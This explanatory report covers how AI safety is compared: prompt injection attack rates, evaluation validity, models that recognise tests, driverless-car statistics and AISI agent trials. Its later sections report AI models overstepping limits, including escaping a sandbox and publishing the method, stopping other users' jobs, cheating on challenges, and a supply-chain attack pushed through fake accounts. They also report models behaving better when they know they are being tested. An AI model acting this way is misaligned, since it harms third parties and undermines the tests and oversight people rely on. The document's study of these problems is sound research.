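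These figures also assume that the yearly risk is known. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be zero every year or 2% every year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a century without disaster is 57% instead of 37%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. Each year without disaster is then some evidence that the risk is zero, though the evidence is weak at first, since such a year is 98% likely even if the risk is 2%.

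### More attempts

Attackers can try again, so a low success rate for a single attempt may offer little protection. In prompt injection, a common kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. From a contest with thousands of expert participants, the firm selected attacks that had worked against several models.

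The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, in a test of agents that use software tools. Anthropic reports much lower rates in a separate coding test, so VentureBeat is mistaken in attributing these figures to coding environments.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. The measured rate rises more slowly:

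| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | A mix of easy and hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder for attackers than others. A failed attempt suggests that the scenario is a hard one, so the next attempt has a lower than average chance of success. The last column assumes that attackers have a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. This simple mix fits the results well, but others would too. For example, attackers might eventually succeed in the remaining scenarios after 10,000 attempts, and three measurements aren't enough to determine whether they ever would.

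The model is therefore more robust than the formula for independent attempts implies, but an attacker who tries a hundred times still succeeds about thirteen times as often as one who tries once.

Persistence also changes how much safer one model is than another. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker refined its attacks as it went along. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with both set to reason at length before answering:

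| Attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 0.3% | 59 |
| 200 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 7 |

Opus 4.5 was much safer in both cases, but "59 times safer" would mislead anyone who expects a determined attacker. That ratio approaches 1 if attackers eventually succeed against both models almost every time. In this test, the attacker did worse than if the attempts had been independent, because 200 independent attempts with a 0.3% chance each would have succeeded about 45% of the time.

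Newer models do better, at least on newer tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For the best model from another company, the rate within fifteen attempts was 16.5%. These figures come from a different benchmark than the Opus 4.5 figures, so they don't show how much Opus 5 has improved on Opus 4.5.

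Developers can also add protection around a model. In Anthropic's own browser test, which gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. If 10,000 agents each met one attack of this quality, about 140 attacks would still succeed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate as a meaningful risk, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The severity of those 140 successes depends on what the agents can do. An agent that only reads public web pages can do far less damage than one that can make payments.

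### More capability

A model can become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

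The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. Anthropic also says that a more capable model often solves problems in ways that users find harder to follow, and that users give it more powers and watch it less because it usually works well.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an old model attempts harm in 10 out of a million tasks and 1% of its attempts succeed, which gives 0.1 successes per million tasks. A new model attempts harm in only 2 out of a million tasks, but it is more skilled, so 10% of its attempts succeed, which gives 0.2. The new model does harm twice as often even though it attempts harm a fifth as often. If each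 success also causes three times as much damage, the risk per task is six times as high.

Some of the relevant skills have grown very fast. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, turned a set of known bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test based on the same bugs, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 out of 250, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its public version, Claude Fable 5.1. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success there doesn't mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer. But behaviour would have to improve a great deal to make up for such an increase in skill.

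Anthropic says it learned how risky early versions of Mythos Preview were only after its staff had begun using them. In one test, an early version broke out of a secured computer, as the tester had asked, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one job on a server, it also stopped everyone's similar jobs. These versions had seemed less risky than Opus 4.6 on every test that measured only the models' inclinations. Those tests may well have been accurate, but they couldn't measure the total risk. Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version, although it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

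Anthropic describes the overall risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. It then rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and the risk from Opus 5 as very low. In August 2026 it raised its rating to "low", which it kept for Mythos 5.1 in September.

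Ratings such as "very low" are too coarse to show how much the risk changed. In April, Anthropic said that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". Such a rating also can't be used in the formula for surviving a century, because it isn't a number. A yearly risk of 0.1% may sound very low, but it leaves almost a 10% chance of disaster over a hundred years. It isn't clear whether Anthropic means a yearly risk above or below 0.1%.

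Anthropic attributes the change to "low" to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so it isn't a measured increase either. Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The incidents included the three cases of unauthorised access that it had disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In all of these tests, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

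The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. This distinction seems too simple, because the incidents were themselves evidence about how far the company could trust its earlier assessments. Such evidence can weaken the case for calling a model safe even if the model hasn't changed.

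### What large reductions are worth

Large reductions in risk can be extremely valuable. Suppose a medical AI system contributes to 1,000 deaths per year and a new version would contribute to only 100. Switching would save 900 lives per year, so keeping the old version for ten years while waiting for one that is guaranteed safe would lead to 9,000 more deaths. The wait might be much longer for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, since nobody knows how to guarantee their safety.

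A temporary measure that reduces risk can also be worth having, even if it isn't safe enough to rely on forever, because it gives researchers more time to find a lasting solution. At a constant risk of 1% per year, the average wait for a disaster is 100 years, and at 0.1% it is 1,000 years. If researchers need twenty years to find a lasting solution, the lower risk raises their chance of finding it before a disaster from 82% to 98%.

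This argument is strongest for harms that are limited in size, that people can recover from, and that happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. Examples include billing errors, the loss of backed-up files, and most traffic accidents. The argument also applies to some irreversible harms. Societies accept medicines that occasionally kill patients because those medicines save many more, and doctors can learn from the deaths.

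The argument is weaker when a single failure could destroy the people or institutions that would have to recover and learn from it. Reducing the risk of such a disaster from 1% to 0.1% is very valuable, more so than the same reduction for a smaller harm, but that doesn't mean anyone should accept the remaining 0.1%. If somebody is going to run one of two systems anyway, the safer one is the better choice however bad the harm is. If they could also run neither, they have to compare the remaining risk with what they would lose by waiting. A delay of a few years would lose the good the system would have done in that time, while an irreversible disaster could eliminate everything that would have come afterwards.

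Anthropic made a similar distinction for Mythos Preview. It judged that the model's benefits, especially for defending computer systems, justified risks that seemed manageable, and it gave access only to selected partners. But it urged those partners not to use the model where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. That advice is sensible, although Anthropic was weighing the risks and benefits of its own product.

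How long a reduction in risk delays a disaster also depends on how people use the safer system. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview widely, with more powers and less supervision, because it was so reliable. If a tenfold reduction in risk per use leads people to use a system ten times as much, they get ten times the benefit at the same yearly risk. That may be a good trade when the risk is billing errors, but when the risk is an irreversible disaster, the expected time until it happens is no longer than before.

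## How can tests show that one system is safer than another?

Evaluators often compare systems by their attack success rates, such as those for Opus 4.5 in the previous section. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Some compare two different quantities, and others measure the right quantity badly. When failures are rare, even a well-designed test may need millions of trials.

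### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These numbers describe only the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment would help other patients requires an inference from a sample to a population. Calling it superior is a further judgment, because survival rates leave out side effects and cost.

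An attack success rate also describes a sample. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria determine which responses count as misbehaviour. The distribution of goals covers what attackers want and how often. The conditions include what attackers know, what resources they have and how often they may try. Changing any of these can change the probability, even for the same system.

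A meaningful comparison requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would lack coherence, no matter how many patients it had. Measurement validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures.

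### Counting the best of many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attack methods had measured their success in different ways. For one method, the original researchers scored a single response to each harmful request and reported a success rate of 31%. For the other, they collected 392 responses to each request, scored the most promising one and reported 89%. They concluded that the second method was more effective, but its higher rate could have come from the extra attempts.

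If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A developer and a critic could therefore correctly report rates of 1% and 98%, respectively, for the same system and the same request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much this way of counting matters. They gave two older chat models 100 harmful requests under 49 output settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. Under almost all settings, about 20% of individual responses complied. But the share of requests that got at least one compliant response was much higher under settings that made responses more varied.

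As with Opus 4.5, the result depends on how much the targets differ in difficulty. If a model always complies with two out of ten requests and never with the other eight, the success rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If it has a 20% chance of complying with each of the ten, the rate rises from 20% after one attempt to almost 100% after 49. Evaluators therefore need to record the results for each request separately and report how they combined them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't explain this clearly.

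### Bad questions and bad judges

Two tests can count attempts in the same way and still produce misleading results if some of the requests they treat as harmful aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. It included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that helpfully answers harmless requests in such a set gets a worse safety score.

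Another cause is the judge, which is often a language model itself. Judges make two kinds of error: they miss some successful attacks, and they count some failed attacks as successes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α).

A judge can have the same overall accuracy for two equally safe systems and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time for each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, which implies the following errors:

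| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Real judges can have this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook one model's distinctive safe behaviour for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

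Evaluators can correct for such errors if people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system separately. They subtract the false alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide the result by the recognition rate minus the false alarm rate. For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, which is the true rate.

False alarms distort results most when real failures are rare. If a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of failed ones, a fall in the true success rate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the measured rate only from about 1.09% to 1.04%. The test makes a system that is twice as safe look less than 5% safer. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every response the judge flags, but they will still miss the successful attacks it overlooked.

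### How many trials are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, an evaluator needs many trials to show that failures are rare. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, evaluators can rule out a failure rate of p or higher once this chance drops below 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

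A system that is good enough can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Evaluators can allow one failure, but then they need about 4.7/p trials.

To compare two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each system is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

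The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. If the systems are equally safe, the test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference, and if they really differ by the stated amount, it should have an 80% chance of finding it. This gives the following numbers of trials per system:

| Failure rate of the safer system | If the other fails 1% of the time | If the other fails 1 in a million times |
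|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 148,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Half as high | 4,700 | 47 million |
| A tenth as high | 1,060 | 10.7 million |

When failures are rare, a test's ability to show that one system is safer depends on how many times the worse system fails during the test. About 47 failures are enough to detect a twofold difference, and about 11 are enough to detect a tenfold difference. If failures become a thousand times rarer, the evaluator needs a thousand times as many trials to see the same number.

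Rare failures make it hard to compare two systems, even when nobody needs to know whether either is safe enough. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 10 million takes more trials than showing that a system with no observed failures has a rate below 1 in a million. A comparison is easier only when at least one system fails fairly often.

Evaluators can save some trials by giving both systems the same test cases. Cases that both systems pass or both fail provide no information about which is safer, so they count only the cases where the results differ. The table below shows how many cases evaluators need to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, depending on how much the two systems' failures overlap.

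| Share of the safer system's failures that the other system shares | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | 4,700 |
| 80% | 2,200 |
| All | 1,560 |

Pairing also ensures that neither system gets an easier test by luck. But it does little to reduce the number of test cases needed when one system is far safer than the other, because the safer system passes most of the cases that the worse one fails. If the systems' failure rates are 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, pairing reduces the requirement only from 10.7 million cases to about 8.7 million, even when the worse system fails every case that the safer one fails.

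All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less information than a thousand different questions.

### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars are unusually easy to compare with a reference system, because human drivers already do the same job and miles are a natural measure of exposure. Even so, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that of US drivers. The figure comes from the 3/p rule, with p equal to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

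Researchers therefore look at more common events, such as injuries and airbag deployments. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by researchers at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that the company's taxis drove without a human driver. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with suspected serious injuries and with airbag deployments than the human benchmarks. The largest total reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and those with reported injuries were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common than in the benchmarks.

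Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large difference in overall crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas and years.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
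|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. This is strong evidence, but the data are too sparse to show whether the cars are safer for cyclists or to show a difference in fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over this distance, and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

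EVwire reports Waymo's more recent claim that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark. That is 45 fewer crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 48 for the benchmark. But the 94% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and 220 million miles is still less than Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths alone.

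Even counting crashes requires judgment. Waymo and other operators had to report very minor contacts to the US government, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that driverless cars have expensive sensors, so a light bump can exceed the damage threshold for a reportable crash. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Police involvement was much more common in the incidents they considered reportable, which supports their judgments, but another team might have drawn the line elsewhere.

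The driving conditions also differed. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, where the driverless Waymo cars didn't operate at the time. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Since nobody had published mileage by speed limit, they couldn't tell how much of the difference in crash rates came from easier roads. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

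Injury figures can also mislead because a driverless car may be empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless cars from several operators and found that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries. Jang warns that adjusting for empty vehicles may introduce its own bias, because trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day from trips without them. Empty cars reduce injuries, but that doesn't show that the software drives better.

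The result also depends on the human benchmark, which includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average human doesn't make a car safe. The cars that humans drive matter too, since newer ones have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for humans in newer cars with modern driver assistance. The choice of benchmark made little difference here, but it could matter more for a system with a smaller advantage.

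Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. Jang partly avoids this problem by comparing how often driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind with how often they are hit from behind. Human drivers do each equally often. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. This suggests that they are less likely than human drivers to run into the car in front, as long as being hit from behind is a fair measure of how much they drive. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers may hit them more often, which would lower the ratio without making the cars safer. Jang found no sign of this bias in the data, but the method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

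### Comparison without a right answer

Evaluators can't count the failures of many AI systems because they don't know what the correct output was. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons for this. The truth may be unknowable, such as whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released on bail. It may emerge only years later, as when an approved supplier turns out to be fraudulent. Establishing it may cost too much, or an organisation may not want to record how often its staff are wrong.

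Chen and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, propose estimating marginal risk instead, which they define as the new system's risk minus the risk of the system it would replace. Their framework has three groups of measures:

- **Predictability:** whether a system gives similar answers when evaluators repeat or reword a question.
- **Capability:** how well it performs on standard tests and in the intended workflow.
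- **Interaction dominance:** how often it wins games against the other system, such as attempts to change the opponent's mind.

One system counts as safer than another only if it meets the first section's standard for "safer without qualification" on the chosen measures. Otherwise, the evaluator has to call them incomparable and say what further evidence could show which is safer. This is more honest than combining conflicting results into a single score with arbitrary weights. But the measures are only indirectly related to harm. For example, a biased system can be very consistent, and a system that wins persuasion games may be more dangerous because it is persuasive.

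The framework also assumes that the existing system's risk is tolerable. In the paper's case study, an organisation has two people score each application and considers replacing one of them with an AI system. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI introduces no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards, but they find that applicants might manipulate it through prompt injection. Comparing the AI's consistency with that of human reviewers wouldn't show how serious that risk is. The researchers also find small shifts that may favour large vendors, but give no figures.

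*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a pattern for a safety case. The main claim is that the new system is at least as safe as a named reference system for a stated task. To support it, the developer has to show that the two systems do comparable work, justify the choice of reference system, and use a non-inferiority test to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any increase in risk is below a limit set in advance.

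Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to government tenders, using 200 artificial cases. They report an inconsistency of 2.8% for a human working with an AI reviewer and 3.0% for two humans, and conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI process. This conclusion seems too strong because, if the percentages are shares of cases, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one case in 200. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the AI process could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points worse to about 3.5 points better.

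They also compare the 2.8% with a limit of 5%, whereas a non-inferiority test would apply the limit to the difference between the two processes. A limit of 5 percentage points on that difference would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. The result is decent evidence that the AI reviewer doesn't disrupt the process much, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. For a stronger conclusion, experts could carefully review some of the tenders where the AI and human scores differ most, along with a random sample of those where they agree.

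### Models that recognise tests

A comparison can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well do better.

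A model that recognises a test may behave differently, though not necessarily. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a change when they manipulated how much a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test. Making the model more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, and making it less aware increased them.

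If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, it can score better than a model that is safer in real use. For example, model A might fail 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time otherwise, while model B always fails 1% of the time. If A recognises 80% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. This is about half of B's rate, but in real use A fails twice as often as B, assuming that it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

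More trials would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong answer. Giving both models the same cases doesn't help either, because A can pass by recognising that they are tests, which B doesn't need to do. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by using records of actual use, and check whether a model behaves worse as the tests become harder to recognise. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The best check is to compare test results with failures in real use, although this is slow if the failures are rare.

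### Safety scores that measure capability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability improvements as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then checked how strongly that score correlated with safety scores across dozens of models. Many safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, correlated strongly with capability. Others, such as some tests of bias, did not. More capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

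A correlation of 0.9 means that capability statistically accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores, so a new model could score better than its predecessor even if its developer did no more work on safety. The improvement may still be real, since a medical chatbot that knows more probably makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But a higher score is weak evidence of whether the model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, and greater capability can make both risks worse.

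In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and other colleagues later tried to separate the two by distinguishing honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then put it under pressure to say something else. They count the model as dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief, not if it sincerely repeats a falsehood. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that combined the two measures could have made them look better behaved when they only knew more.

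MARIA doesn't fully resolve this problem. Chen and colleagues treat greater capability as a sign of both better performance and greater potential for harm, so evaluators still have to decide which matters more for a given use. They can test a safety measure by comparing the same model with and without it. They can compare different developers' models by choosing ones of similar capability, or by checking whether a model is safer than its capability score would predict.

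## What have comparisons of current AI models found?

Most public comparisons of AI models measure how well the models refuse harmful requests, and the leading models now score too close together to rank. Tests of agents that work on their own show larger differences, but the models' ranking can reverse from one test to another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of OpenAI's tests but much worse in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

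### Two kinds of claim on one scale

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, testers use prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses from a system in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. The system's grade depends on the share of its responses that violate the benchmark's standard.

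Four of the five grades are relative to a reference system, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of the two safest small models that anyone can download. MLCommons uses a fixed rate for the top grade. The last two columns below show the grade boundaries for two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% | If the reference rate is 0.5% |
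|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 3–6% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% | Over 1.5% |

A chatbot that violates the standard in 0.8% of its responses is Very Good if the reference rate is 2%. If small models improve and the reference rate falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot is only Fair. A chatbot with a rate of 0.05% is Excellent either way. "Very Good" is therefore a comparative claim, while "Excellent" is a threshold claim about the violation rate. That rate isn't a measure of risk, because it doesn't account for how often users send prompts like those tested or how much damage the answers do.

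The two parts of the scale are also consistent only if the reference rate is above 0.2%. If it were 0.15%, a system with a rate of 0.09% would be graded Excellent despite being well short of twice as safe as the reference system. By the 3/p rule from the previous section, a developer would need about 3,000 responses per hazard, with no violations, to show that a system deserves the top grade for every hazard.

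At launch, the benchmark covered only single exchanges in English, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes. MLCommons left out hazards that emerge over longer interactions, so a good grade is evidence about a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions.

### Refusing harmful requests

Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024, according to a count cited in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024). HELM Safety therefore gives every model the same five tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest also checks whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and BBQ measures social bias.

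The scores below are from October 2025 and have a maximum of 1. They come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), which covers a second Stanford benchmark with a broader range of risks.

| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | HELM AIR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
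| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

HarmBench accounts for most of the differences in the HELM Safety averages. Without it, the top three models would tie at 0.98. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a database page on the next version of HELM Safety, now marks even this test as saturated, and the database lists SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest as saturated too. HELM Safety can still distinguish much less safe models from safer ones, but it can no longer rank the leading models.

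A high HELM Safety score also doesn't show that a model can withstand an attack, because HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests directly. The original HarmBench disguises them with 16 attack methods.

HELM AIR separates the models more clearly and ranks these six in nearly the same order. GPT-5's lead over Claude at the top depends on system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Claude is slightly ahead on content safety and societal risks, and the two tie on legal risks. Neither is safer without qualification, and someone who cared mainly about harmful content could reasonably prefer Claude.

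### Developers test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. The researchers tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, and for the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. They switched off some of the safeguards around the models. OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety and misalignment tests on Anthropic's models.

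OpenAI's models differed from one another more than a ranking of companies would suggest. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

How o4-mini compared with other models depended on the behaviour tested. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, o4-mini, o3 and Claude 4 were among the models that resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A model that resists jailbreaks may still be too willing to help with requests it should refuse, and a buyer who looked only at jailbreak results would have missed this problem.

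### Comparisons of agents in 2026

AISI has since compared agents from both companies on cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must find hidden text by breaking into a simulated system under clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of runs in which each model used shortcuts or prohibited actions: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

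GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily explain the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, some agents in a UK AISI test went beyond cheating and took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, which AISI ran with several models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that its target used, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

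AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a difficult challenge and a list of permitted targets. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that list. When a model stopped, they read its reasoning to find out why.

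| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
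| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

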